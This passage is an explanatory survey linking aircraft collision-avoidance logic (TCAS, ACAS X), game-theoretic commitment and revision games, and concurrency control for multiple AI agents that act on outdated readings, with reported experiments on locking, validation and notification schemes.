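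The wider case for the upgrade was based on a small number of events. The *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, estimated 4.7 failures to reverse and 0.022 resulting collisions per million flight hours, or about one collision for every 210 failures. Combined with a second fault, in which pilots misread an instruction to adjust their vertical speed, these failures were expected to cause a collision over Europe every three years, with a likely range of two to five. EUROCONTROL's *Collision Risk Due to TCAS Safety Issues* (2010) added newer British and French data and lengthened the interval to 7.5 years. Neither figure is precise, since the newer data contained only four relevant events in 3.4 million flight hours. But even the lower risk was about ten times the tolerable rate, which was enough to justify changing the software.

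FlightGlobal reported that researchers had found eight other cases of this kind in Europe over five years, and that they estimated the upgrade could lengthen the interval between collisions from three years to as many as twelve. On those figures, the upgrade would remove at most three quarters of the risk.

Some of the remaining risk comes from the limit on reversals. Suppose a crew ignores an instruction to climb, TCAS reverses both aircraft's instructions, and the crew then decides to climb after all. Both aircraft are now climbing, and TCAS can't reverse the instructions again. Allowing more reversals would help, but pilots who receive a new direction every few seconds may stop obeying any of them. The system also depends on how pilots respond, and according to a 2017 European estimate, they followed about a quarter of instructions inaccurately.

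### ACAS X: a table instead of rules

Engineers wrote the conditions for a reversal in TCAS by hand and corrected them after accidents. Its successor, ACAS X, selects instructions using a table computed in advance. The designers describe an encounter by the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left before a potential collision and the instruction currently in force. They assign probabilities to how the aircraft will move next, including the chance that the pilot responds late. They also set a very high penalty for a collision and low penalties for an alert or a change of instruction.

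The computer then works backwards from the closest point, a method called dynamic programming. For each situation and each possible instruction, it calculates

cost = immediate cost + average of the lowest costs obtainable one step later.

In flight, the unit looks up these costs every second. It can't measure the situation exactly, so it averages each instruction's cost over the situations that fit its readings and chooses the instruction with the lowest average.

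Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for a reversal. If keeping the present instruction leaves a collision risk of 0.08 and reversing leaves 0.03, the totals are 0.08 and 0.04, so the unit reverses. If keeping it leaves a risk of only 0.035, the unit doesn't reverse, because that would lower the risk by 0.005, which is less than the penalty for reversing. These made-up numbers show how the table can do without a fixed minimum of 100 feet. A difference of 80 feet may be enough for a reversal if the danger is great, while 150 feet may not be if the present instruction is working.

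Each entry in the table also assumes that the unit will choose the best instruction again a second later, so the score for waiting already includes the chance to learn more and revise the decision. TCAS instead compares a full climb with a full descent, and applies its rules for strengthening and reversing only if the chosen maneuver goes wrong.

Aircraft still need to coordinate when their moves are optimised, because if each looked up its own best move independently, both might choose to climb. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, therefore exchanges the same kind of messages as TCAS and uses transponder addresses to settle conflicts, which also lets it work with aircraft that still carry TCAS. The table's advice also depends on how accurate its probabilities are. A crew that keeps descending because a controller told it to is following an instruction, not just responding slowly, and a model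 that treats its movements as random may take longer than necessary to detect this.

Engineers can read a hand-written rule and look for cases it misses. They can hardly do this with a table of costs, so they depend more on simulation. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 on simulated close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. At EUROCONTROL's revised rate for the two old faults, about 290 collisions would occur in that many hours of real flying.

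## Committing before others move

The pilots of two converging airliners have no preference about which of them climbs, so the collision-avoidance system TCAS can decide by comparing their transponder addresses. When two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge, each wants the other to give way, and a driver who can easily back out is easier to pressure into yielding.

Being able to change course does no harm to an agent acting alone, because it can leave the option unused. The agent described earlier, whose measure of risk became stricter partway through, is an exception because its later choices conflict with its own plan. When others are watching, the option can harm even an agent that reasons well, because the others act on how they expect the agent to use it.

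Suppose the lorry is three minutes into its crossing and the driver opposite is impatient. The lorry driver loses 100 if the two meet, but only 3 by backing out. The driver opposite can work this out, so they enter and the lorry reverses. Now suppose another vehicle has pulled onto the bridge behind the lorry, so it can't reverse. If the driver opposite sees this, they know the two would meet if they entered, so they wait and the lorry driver gains 10. The lorry driver is 13 better off because they can't reverse. But if the driver opposite doesn't notice the second vehicle, they enter as before, and the lorry driver loses 100.

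### Commitments that others can see

The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in 1960 with the example of an army that burns the bridges behind it. In Caruana and Einav's version, an enemy is considering an attack. If the army can no longer retreat, the enemy stays away because it would suffer a heavy loss by attacking.

Huck and Müller write in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) that Schelling named two conditions for a commitment to bring an advantage. It must be irreversible, and the other side must reliably learn of it. If an army destroys the bridges behind it and the enemy doesn't know, the enemy attacks anyway, and the army has only lost its way out. A secret commitment can still help an agent keep to its own plan, but it can't influence anyone else.

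Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the commitment removes its advantage. Huck and Müller tested this with a game in which a leader chooses left or right and a follower then does the same. These are the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first:

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
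| **Leader chooses right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader, so if the leader visibly chooses left, the follower does too and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower can't see the choice, the leader does better by choosing right, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also chooses right, so the leader gets only 3.20.

Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader has chosen left will treat a report of "right" as an error and still choose left. The leader can then choose right and collect 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader always chooses left. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to choose right.

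Van Damme and Hurkens replied that players may randomise. In one equilibrium of this game, the leader chooses left 99 percent of the time, and the follower always acts on a report of "left" but acts on "right" only about half the time. The leader then averages 4.78, nearly the full value of the commitment. With errors in 10 percent of reports, the average is still 4.60. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example and found one of this kind whenever the report is accurate at least three quarters of the time.

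The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens. With a 1 percent error rate, 13 of 20 leaders chose left in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10 percent error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with the same 10 percent rate, 9 of 11 leaders chose left in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly treated the report as accurate, and leaders learned to rely on this. The students knew the exact error rate and had several rounds to learn, unlike strangers who meet once on a bridge.

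A commitment that takes effort to observe may be weaker than one that others see imperfectly. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, if the follower has to bear even a small cost to observe the leader, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe at all. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to check, because checking can't change the follower's decision. But if the follower doesn't check, the leader has no reason to keep to the commitment. Making a commitment hard to miss is therefore safer than making it merely possible to verify.

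### An entry game with rising costs

In Schelling's story, the result depends on who acts first. If the enemy can commit to attacking before the army burns its bridges, the enemy wins easily. Caruana and Einav wanted a model in which the order of moves doesn't determine the result in advance, so they let both sides change their plans as often as they like, with a penalty for each change that rises with time.

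In their main example, a company already in a market (the incumbent) decides whether to prepare for a fight, and a rival (the entrant) decides whether to enter. The incumbent's payoff comes first:

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If the incumbent had to make a final choice first, it would fight and the entrant would stay out. If the entrant had to choose first, it would enter and the incumbent would let it in. In Caruana and Einav's version, time runs from 0 to 20 and the two take turns every hundredth of a unit. The first choice is free, and changing it at time t costs t. Only the plans in force at the end count. The solution works backwards:

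- **After 10,** nobody changes anything, because no change can gain more than 10.
- **Between 5 and 10,** an entrant facing a fight withdraws at once, because this avoids a loss of 10 and costs less than that. No other change is worth its cost.
- **Just before 5,** an incumbent that has let the entrant in would switch to fighting. The entrant would then withdraw, which raises the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10 at a cost of slightly less than 5.
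- **Between 2 and 5,** an entrant that plans to enter foresees this and withdraws at once, since withdrawing later would cost more.
- **Before 2,** an incumbent that plans to fight drops the plan. The entrant will stay out anyway, and not fighting raises the incumbent's payoff from 10 to 12.

The entrant therefore stays out from the start, the incumbent doesn't prepare to fight, and neither changes its plan. The incumbent gets 12, more than it would get by committing to fight at the outset.

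The incumbent benefits here from being free to revise its choice. Entering gains the entrant 3, so entry stops being worthwhile at time 3, while the incumbent can still respond profitably until time 5. The entrant, however, is worse off because it is free to withdraw. If the entrant could commit to entering, the incumbent would get 2 by fighting and 5 by giving way, so the incumbent would give way and the entrant would gain 3.

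The example also shows that the side with less to gain from backing down gets to commit. When the incumbent is fighting and the entrant is entering, each wants the other to back down. Backing down gains the incumbent 3 and the entrant 10, so as the cost of backing down rises, the incumbent is the first to reach the point where it won't, and the entrant has to leave. If a fight cost the entrant only 2 instead of 10, the entrant would reach that point first and the incumbent would let it in.

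Caruana and Einav see a similar pattern in the contest between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large airliner. Both companies had put resources into one, but a new plane would have taken sales from Boeing's 747, so Boeing had more to gain from backing off, and it did.

Sometimes a player has to keep up a costly position for a while. Suppose the incumbent gets 20 if left in peace, and the entrant would gain 8 from entering unopposed. The incumbent prepares to fight from the start and stops at time 8, when entering is no longer worthwhile. It pays 8 to change its plan and ends with 12, compared with 10 if it had kept the plan to fight. If it dropped the plan at time 6, the entrant would come in, and switching back to fighting would cost the incumbent too much.

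Caruana and Einav prove that with two players, the order and exact timing of the moves make no difference if both can revise often enough. Each player needs only one chance to act after each critical time, and the two players' critical times normally differ. But when they coincide, as they may for two identical drivers who each hope the other will give way, the result can depend on who happens to move first.

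With three or more players, the result generally does not hold. Suppose players 1 and 2 would both want to move away from a combination of plans, and player 3 would like the outcome if player 1 moved but not if player 2 did. Whether player 3 should bring about that combination depends on who has the next turn, however short the turns are. Caruana and Einav believe that some games with many players, such as price competition, avoid this problem.

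The model also assumes that everyone sees every change of plan and knows what everyone else stands to gain. An entrant that wrongly thought a fight would cost the incumbent too much might enter and stay past time 5, and by then both would have reason to regret it.

### Revising until a deadline

In the revision games described earlier, players can change their plans without penalty, but the chances to do so come at random and end at a deadline. The question is whether players can cooperate in such a game even though they interact only once.

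Kamada and Kandori (2019), in *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, begin with two samurai hired to defend a village. Bandits will attack once, and on any night before then the chance of an attack is p. If both samurai defend, each gets 2, and if both hide, each gets 0. If only one hides, that one gets 3 and the other −1. In a single night's encounter, both would hide. But each can see every evening whether the other has turned up at the gate, and both can follow the rule "defend until someone hides, then hide for good". Hiding tonight gains 1 if the attack comes tonight and forfeits 2 if it comes later. If the samurai care equally about all future nights, defending is better as long as

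p × 1 < (1 − p) × 2,

so they can cooperate if the chance of an attack on any given night is below two thirds.

A known deadline makes this harder, because the threat of future punishment weakens as the deadline approaches. In another of their examples, two players each choose an amount a to give, which adds a to the other player's payoff and subtracts a² from the giver's. If both gave 0.5, each would gain 0.25, but in a single simultaneous choice neither would give anything. If they instead get chances to revise their choices together, once a minute on average, the best plan they can sustain is to give 0.5 until one minute before the deadline and then reduce the amount steadily, to 0.25 with half a minute left and to nothing at the end.

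With one minute left, a player who gives nothing saves 0.25. The probability that no further chance to revise will come is 0.37, so giving nothing gains the player 0.092 on average. If a chance does come, both players will give nothing from then on, and the lost cooperation is also worth 0.092 on average. The plan therefore sets cooperation at the highest level that the threat of ending it can sustain. Over the whole game, the players get 74 percent of what full cooperation would bring.

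Cooperation survives here because the temptation to cheat shrinks faster than the benefit of cooperating as the amounts given get smaller. When both agents give 0.01, each would save 0.0001 by cheating but gains 0.0099 by cooperating. If giving an amount a reduced the giver's payoff by a/2 instead of a², both figures would be 0.005. The temptation would equal the benefit at every level, and no cooperation would survive, because there is almost no chance of punishment close to the deadline. Agents that want to cooperate up to a deadline should therefore leave only small steps for the end.

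Punishing forever is also a poor rule when people make mistakes. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, propose a punishment that lasts for a set fraction of the remaining time. If the fraction is one half and someone deviates ten minutes before the deadline, both players stop cooperating for five minutes and then resume the plan. In their tests, this was more robust than permanent punishment. But a milder threat deters less, so the players may have to settle for a less ambitious plan.

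### Taking turns to revise

In those examples, both players revise at the same moments. If their chances to revise come at different times, one player can lead. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which two players can join a venture or play safe. Each gets 2 if both join and 1 if both play safe. A player who joins alone gets −10, while the other gets 1.

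Suppose both are playing safe, and one gets a chance to revise with t minutes left. If that player joins, the other will do so at the next opportunity, and neither will then want to leave. If such opportunities come once a minute on average, the probability that the other gets none is e^(−t), so a player who joins can expect at least

2 − 12e^(−t).

When more than about two and a half minutes remain, this is more than the payoff of 1 from playing safe. Calcagno and colleagues prove that, given enough time, any two-player game with one outcome that is best for both players will almost certainly end at that outcome. The leader's preparation is worth following because the leader may get no chance to reverse it. If both players could revise only at the same moments, playing safe throughout would remain an equilibrium.

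With three players, leading may not work. In one counterexample, everyone gets 1 if all three join. If one drops out, everyone gets −1. If two drop out, they get 0 and the one who stays gets −1. Once one player is out, each of the others fears being the last to leave, so whoever gets the first chance leaves, even though the missing player might have come back. This failure is less likely the more closely the players' interests agree.

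When each player prefers a different outcome, having fewer chances to revise can be an advantage. Suppose two players want to meet, and one gets 2 and the other 1 at the first meeting place, with the payoffs reversed at the second. If they are otherwise alike, the player who can revise less often gets their preferred place, because the other has to adapt. But Gensbittel, Lovo and colleagues (2018) prove in *Zero-sum revision games* that being able to revise more often is better when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. An opponent who knows that a player is stuck will exploit it. If no pair of actions is stable in such a game, the players keep their prepared actions until the deadline is near and then change them at every opportunity.

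### A stag hunt with a glimpse of the other's equipment

In Kuhle's stag hunt, described at the start, neither hunter can commit first, because both prepare at the same time and either can still call off the hunt after glimpsing the other's equipment. As a made-up example, suppose each hunter gets 10 if both hunt the stag and 5 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the one hunting hares gets 6.

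Without mistakes, both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Now suppose that the other hunter nearly always prepares for hares but, in 5 percent of rounds, mistakenly prepares for the stag and goes ahead. The first hunter can take advantage of this by preparing for the stag every time and going ahead only when the glimpse shows stag equipment. If ε is the rate of mistakes and p is the accuracy of the glimpse, the probability that the other really has stag equipment is then

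pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.99, the posterior probability after a favourable glimpse is 0.0495 / (0.0495 + 0.0095), or 0.84. The glimpse has a likelihood ratio of 99, which turns prior odds of 1:19 into posterior odds of 99:19.

Going ahead after a favourable glimpse brings 0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × 1 = 8.55 on average. But the hunter has to wait about 17 rounds for one, and each revision reduces the value of whatever comes later. This table shows what the strategy is worth at the start:

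| Accuracy of the glimpse | Probability after a favourable glimpse | Value if each revision loses 1% | Value if each revision loses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 3.67 | 2.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 5.02 | 2.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 7.37 | 3.30 |

Simply hunting hares is worth 5.05, so waiting for a stag is better only in the bottom row, and only if the penalty for revising is small. Kuhle proves that for any fixed rate of mistakes of this kind, hunting hares stops being an equilibrium once glimpses are accurate enough and the penalty for revising is small enough. In the limit, the probability that the hunters catch the stag approaches one. Mistakes in the other direction undermine the stag hunt only if they are common, which with these payoffs means at least 44 percent of rounds.

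However, Kuhle's theorem guarantees little unless glimpses are very accurate and each revision loses very little. If both hunters make mistakes in 5 percent of rounds, glimpses are 99 percent accurate and each revision loses 1 percent, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.29 on the probability of a stag hunt. With 99.9 percent accuracy and a loss of 0.1 percent, the bound rises to 0.91. The true probabilities may be higher.

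The result also depends on each hunter's right to call off the hunt. Suppose either hunter can force it to go ahead without penalty. A hunter with hare equipment who faces one with stag equipment gets 6 by forcing the hunt, and the other gets 1. Preparing for the stag against someone who usually prepares for hares and forces the hunt is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, compared with 5.05 for hunting hares. Glimpses no longer help, because the hunter can't act on an unfavourable one, and all the equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt return. The safe equilibrium can survive if the penalty for forcing is small, but if it exceeds 6, no hunter with hare equipment will force the hunt, and the original result holds again.

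In a pure conflict, the power to force or refuse a battle is valuable in itself. Kuhle (2024) considers two commanders who each have a two in three chance of reading the other's preparations correctly, in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*. If both must agree to a battle, each wins half the time. A commander who can force a battle wins two thirds of the time, and one who can also withdraw whenever the enemy is willing to fight wins four fifths of the time. The opponent's best defence is to use decoys, which make preparations harder to read.

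### "I proceed only if you do"

A hunter can prepare for the stag but go ahead only after seeing the other hunter with stag equipment. This rule falls between a firm commitment and complete freedom. It encourages the other hunter to join, while leaving the first with little risk of hunting alone. If a player can bind itself to such a rule and others can see that it is bound, the rule becomes a conditional commitment.

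Suppose the bandits are certain to attack tonight, so the samurai can't punish each other later. One samurai makes a binding promise: "I will defend if you have made this same promise, and otherwise I will hide." The other now gets 2 by making the promise and nothing by refusing, so both defend.

This works only if each can check what the other has promised. Suppose each reads the other's rule correctly with probability q. Two honest samurai then get 2q each on average, and a cheat who always hides gets 3(1 − q), so honesty is better if q is above 0.6. The threshold is this low because a samurai who defends alone loses only 1. If he lost 100, q would have to be above 0.98. Checking is also hard because equipment shows what someone is ready to do, but not under what conditions they will do it. Kuhle cites a model by Bachi and colleagues (2019) in which players can give up some of their payoff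 to disguise their strategies.

Even a perfectly visible conditional commitment doesn't guarantee a good result. Kuhle notes that in this model and a related one by Block and Levine, letting players see each other's strategies increases the number of possible equilibria. For example, one samurai might promise to defend only if the other also hands over part of the reward, and the other might do better by accepting than refusing.

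The simplest promise, "I proceed only if you do", can also fail when both players make it, because both promises are kept whether both players proceed or neither does. Kuhle's game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which both hunters revise forever and get nothing, which is worse than any hunt. This equilibrium disappears if each hunter sometimes goes ahead by mistake, but an agent can't rely on the other's mistakes.

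It is better to decide in advance who goes first. In a 1981 procedure by Kalai, which Kuhle describes, players announce their strategies over a fixed number of rounds. Anyone who changes their strategy during a round is locked into the change, and the others see it before they respond. One player can therefore commit to cooperating, and the other can safely follow. If neither is willing to go first, a third party can collect both promises and release both players at the same time. The players can also divide the action into small steps and take each one only if the other took the last, as the samurai do each night. In every case, the promise needs an expiry time so that an agent waiting for an answer still has time to withdraw.

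### When to close an exit

Giving up the option to back out can help an agent only when each side wants the other to give way but both would lose from a collision. If both sides want the same outcome, the agent can lead by preparing the right action, and it should keep the option in case it has misread the situation. In a pure conflict, it should keep the option because the opponent would exploit its absence.

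In such cases, what matters is how far closing the exit reduces the chance that the other agent blocks the way. Let e be the probability that it does so when it knows the exit is open, and r the probability that it still does so after the exit has closed. With G, H and w as before for the gain, the harm and the withdrawal cost, keeping the exit is worth G(1 − e) − we, and closing it is worth G(1 − r) − Hr. Closing is better if

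r / e < (G + w) / (G + H).

The right-hand side is the withdrawal threshold from the earlier section. On the bridge at minute three, it is 13/110, or 0.118, so closing the exit is worthwhile only if it cuts the other driver's chance of entering by a factor of at least 8.5. If a meeting were ten times as bad, the factor would be 78. An agent whose action could do serious harm should therefore nearly always keep its exit, even if others sometimes take advantage of its ability to withdraw.

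This comparison too strongly favours closing the exit, because it assumes that the agent would withdraw only in response to the other agent. A lorry that can't reverse is also stuck if the road ahead collapses. However, the comparison overvalues the exit if the agent won't notice the other's move in time to use it.

r is small only if the other agent sees that the exit has closed, believes that it can't reopen, and can still give way. This is harder to ensure with several agents. If three impatient drivers are waiting on the far bank and each has an independent 5 percent chance of not noticing that the lorry is stuck, the chance that at least one doesn't notice is 14 percent. That exceeds the limit of 11.8 percent even if one of them was certain to enter while the exit was open, so the lorry driver should keep the way back clear.

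## Keeping several AI agents from acting on outdated readings

AI agents that share files or servers often can't see what the others have done, whereas the players in the games above usually can, at least roughly. If one agent changes a setting that another has already read, the second may finish its task with the old value without noticing the change.

### The gap between check and use

Security researchers call the time between reading something and acting on it the gap between check and use. If the thing changes during this gap, the agent is relying on a stale reading. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe, for example, an agent that looks after an online shop. It reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping, and someone then lowers the minimum to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent answers that it doesn't qualify.

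In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 everyday tasks for AI agents, such as email, banking and travel tasks. In 56 of them, a later step relied on an earlier reading that someone else could have made out of date. They labelled the tasks by hand and didn't measure how often anything changes before the later step, so the figure shows only that the opportunity for such changes is common.

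Agents built on language models are especially prone to acting on outdated readings. When such an agent reads a value, the value enters its context, the text the model works from, and stays there unchanged. The model keeps treating that value as current unless the agent reads it again or is told it has changed.

The gap can also be long. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a simple tool call takes milliseconds, but the model may spend seconds or minutes deciding what to do next. If other agents change a setting at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that it changes within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/600). That is 0.3 percent for the 1.7-second gap that Lilienthal and Hong measured between two tool calls, but 39 percent for a five-minute gap. Lilienthal and Hong shortened their gap to 0.07 seconds by merging the two calls, which is possible only if the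 agent doesn't need to think between them.

Finally, these agents read widely. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents search entire code repositories and list everything on a server. If an agent has read 20 settings and each changes once an hour on average, the chance that at least one changes within five minutes is 81 percent. Most of these changes won't affect the agent's task, so restarting after every one would waste much of its work.

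### A faulty setting copied before its repair

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case in which two agents worked on the same cluster, a group of computers that run services together. A bad update had left three services with a faulty image, the packaged software that a service runs. The repair agent had to find and fix every affected service. The release agent had to prepare a canary for one of them, geo, using the same image as geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of the live traffic.

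| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the faulty image |
| 4.5 s | The release agent reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. The canary had no running copies yet, so no alarm would sound until it received live traffic.

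The canary would have ended up with the right image if the two agents had run one after the other, in either order. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary would have copied the repaired image. If the release agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four faulty services and fixed them all.

A run in which agents work at the same time is *serializable* if running them one after another, in some order, would have given each agent the same readings and left everything in the same final state. This run is not serializable because each agent would have to go first. The release agent read geo's image before the repair, and the repair agent listed the services before the canary existed.

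Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This is slightly overstated. When the repair agent listed the services again at the end, it saw the canary but decided it wasn't part of the task. A more careful agent might have checked the canary's image.

### Locks, restarts and separate copies

Databases have had the same problem for decades, and one standard solution is locking. An agent locks each item it reads or writes and keeps the lock until it finishes. Several agents may read the same item at once, but none can change it while another has it locked.

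When Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with locks, the agents blocked each other. The release agent couldn't add a service to the list that the repair agent had locked, and the repair agent couldn't change geo's image because the release agent had locked it. The control program broke this deadlock by cancelling and restarting the release agent's work. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents worked one after the other.

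Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, let its agents manage their own locks. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, partly because they held locks too long or failed to release them. Even when the locks worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting.

Another solution is to let each agent work freely and check at the end whether anything it read has changed. If so, the program discards the agent's work and the agent starts again. In the canary case, the release agent lost about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds. The program must also hold back each agent's changes until the check, which is impossible if the agent has to see how a live system responds before choosing its next step. Cursor found a version of this method simpler and more robust than locks, but reports that its agents remained confused.

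In the canary case, the agents had divided the work in advance, with one changing only existing services and the other only creating a new one. This did not prevent the problem, which came from what they read.

Agents can also work on separate copies and merge them later, which suits software projects. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents with separate copies succeeded on 63.3 percent of tasks, compared with 55.5 percent for agents in a shared workspace and 57.2 percent for a single agent. Anthropic has combined separate copies with task locks to keep two agents from taking the same task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

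A merge can also go wrong without any visible conflict. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent writes code that calls a function while another renames the function in a different file. The two edits don't overlap, so they merge cleanly, but the program no longer works. Running tests after the merge can catch this. There is usually no way to make a separate copy of a live cluster or a payment system.

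### Notifying the agent that relied on the old value

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, lets agents continue and notifies them of changes that may matter. A control program handles every tool call as follows:

1. Before the agents start, it puts them in a fixed order.
2. When an agent reads something, the program shows it the changes made by agents earlier in the order and hides those made by later ones.
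3. Changes take effect immediately. If they arrive in the wrong order, the program undoes the later agent's change where necessary and applies both in the right order. Each tool has to save whatever is needed to undo its action before it acts.
4. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the program notifies the later agent, which repairs whatever depended on the old value.

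An action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, has to wait until all earlier agents have finished.

The fixed order prevents endless repairs. Suppose x and y are both 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. If both read 8, both write 4. If each then learned of the other's change, they would both write 2, then 1, and never stop. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores changes to y. The second corrects y to 2 and stops. The address rule in TCAS serves the same purpose.

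In the canary case, the repair agent came first in the order. When it fixed geo, the program notified the release agent, which read the image again and corrected the canary with a single command 6.4 seconds after the fix. The run took 32.8 seconds, slightly longer than the 31.8 seconds without coordination. As with repairing a search tree, most of the earlier work is kept, but here a language model decides which parts depended on the change.

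Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten runs of each pair. Speed and token use (the amount of text the model processes) are relative to running the agents one after the other:

| Method | Speed | Token use | Deadlocks or restarts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | – |
| Locking | 1.04 | substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Validation at the end | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts |
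| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | – |

Without coordination, only 13 percent of runs ended in an acceptable state. CoAgent's pass rate was about 5 percentage points below that of agents working one after the other.

The researchers designed every pair of tasks to conflict, which is the worst case for locking and validation. Each run also had only two agents, so the results provide little evidence about large teams.

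Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found lower costs for the older methods. A form of validation increased token use by about 8 percent in one type of task and made no clear difference in the others. Locking multiplied the cost by at most 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another. The costs are probably lower because Khan treats each round of reading, thinking and writing as a separate unit, so a conflict wastes one round instead of a whole task. However, the check then covers only what the agent read in that round, and not the older readings still in its context.

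### What the notified agent has to get right

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's runs are serializable under three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, whatever its place in the order.
- Agents act only through tools that correctly declare what they read and change, and they take in each notification before their next action.
- A notified agent correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and repairs exactly the parts that depended on it.

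The last assumption matters most, because software can control which tools an agent uses but can't ensure that its judgement is right. The assumption failed in 5 of 100 runs, when the agent received the notification but misjudged its relevance. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 11 percent. If each conflict in a long task carried a 5 percent risk, an agent that met twenty of them would have a 64 percent chance of misjudging at least one. The researchers used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and expect stronger models to do better.

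Liu, Fang and Qian's results suggest that the content of the notification also matters. They had three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, answer 40 questions each from a set of files. A fact in the files changed just after the model had read it. With no warning, the models answered 59 of 120 questions correctly. An alert that a file had changed raised this to 80, and a tool that showed the old and new text raised it to 105. CoAgent's notifications include the new value, which may partly explain why its agents made fewer mistakes than those that received only an alert.

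Concord, the researchers' system, replaces the old text in the agent's context, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. With Concord, all 120 answers were right, and the agents used 46 percent fewer tokens than with the comparison tool. But in this test the facts changed almost immediately after the agents had read them. An agent that has worked from the old value for an hour may have drawn conclusions from it that stay in its context after the value is corrected.

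A program can make some of these judgements instead of the agent. Suppose an agent is about to release a data set that has passed validation when someone adds an audit note to the record, or the data fail a new validation. Both changes give the record a new version number, but only the second makes the release unsafe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared a program that blocks an action whenever the version has changed with one that checks a list of conditions the action depends on. In their database tests, the version check blocked 80 percent of the actions that were still safe, while the condition check blocked none of them. Neither allowed an unsafe action when the listed conditions covered the danger.

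However, the condition check missed all five dangers that the researchers left off the list, so an agent still has to judge changes that nobody anticipated. The version check also had a weakness when it relied on the model to supply the version number. Some models often gave the wrong number, and 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe changes, compared with none when the control program kept the number itself.

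### Corrected memory, outdated plan

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a failure that can occur even when an agent has read the latest version of everything. One agent plans to ship an order, and the customer then cancels it. A second agent reads the latest plan and the latest requirement, but follows the plan and ships the order. The plan is still the latest version because nobody has replaced it, but it was based on a requirement that no longer holds.

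In 30 runs without any check, only 3 of the agents carrying out a plan had an outdated copy of the requirement. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement but still took the wrong action because it followed the old plan.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, PlanFence, stores each plan with the exact versions of the facts it was based on. Before an important action, it compares those versions with the current ones. If any fact has changed, the agent may replan once. If the new plan is also out of date, PlanFence blocks the action. In another 30 runs, where the requirement always changed after planning, all the agents with PlanFence completed the task correctly, while agents that only refreshed their memory acted on the old plan every time.

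That comparison was one-sided, because the second group refreshed their memory only after choosing an action. In a fairer version, the agents refreshed it first and chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. But none of the 30 tasks ended correctly, because another agent that checked the work still had the old information and reversed the correct action. A correction therefore has to reach every agent that can still affect the result.

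PlanFence checks only the facts that the application's designers have declared, and something can still change between the check and the action. Frequent changes can also stop all progress. When a relevant fact changed twice a second and replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked the action in all 30 runs.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent used a correction. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs in which one agent had met its duty and the other had not. When the researchers removed details such as whether an agent had received a message, or whether a repair had lasted, 82 percent of the pairs became indistinguishable. This shows that overseers need records of what each agent received and relied on, as well as what the shared memory contained. The figure doesn't measure how often real logs lack these details, because the researchers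 chose what to remove.

### How much of the problem is concurrency?

Concurrency control is the set of methods for keeping simultaneous work from interfering. Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication between AI agents are concurrency problems, and that designers should prioritize preventing them.

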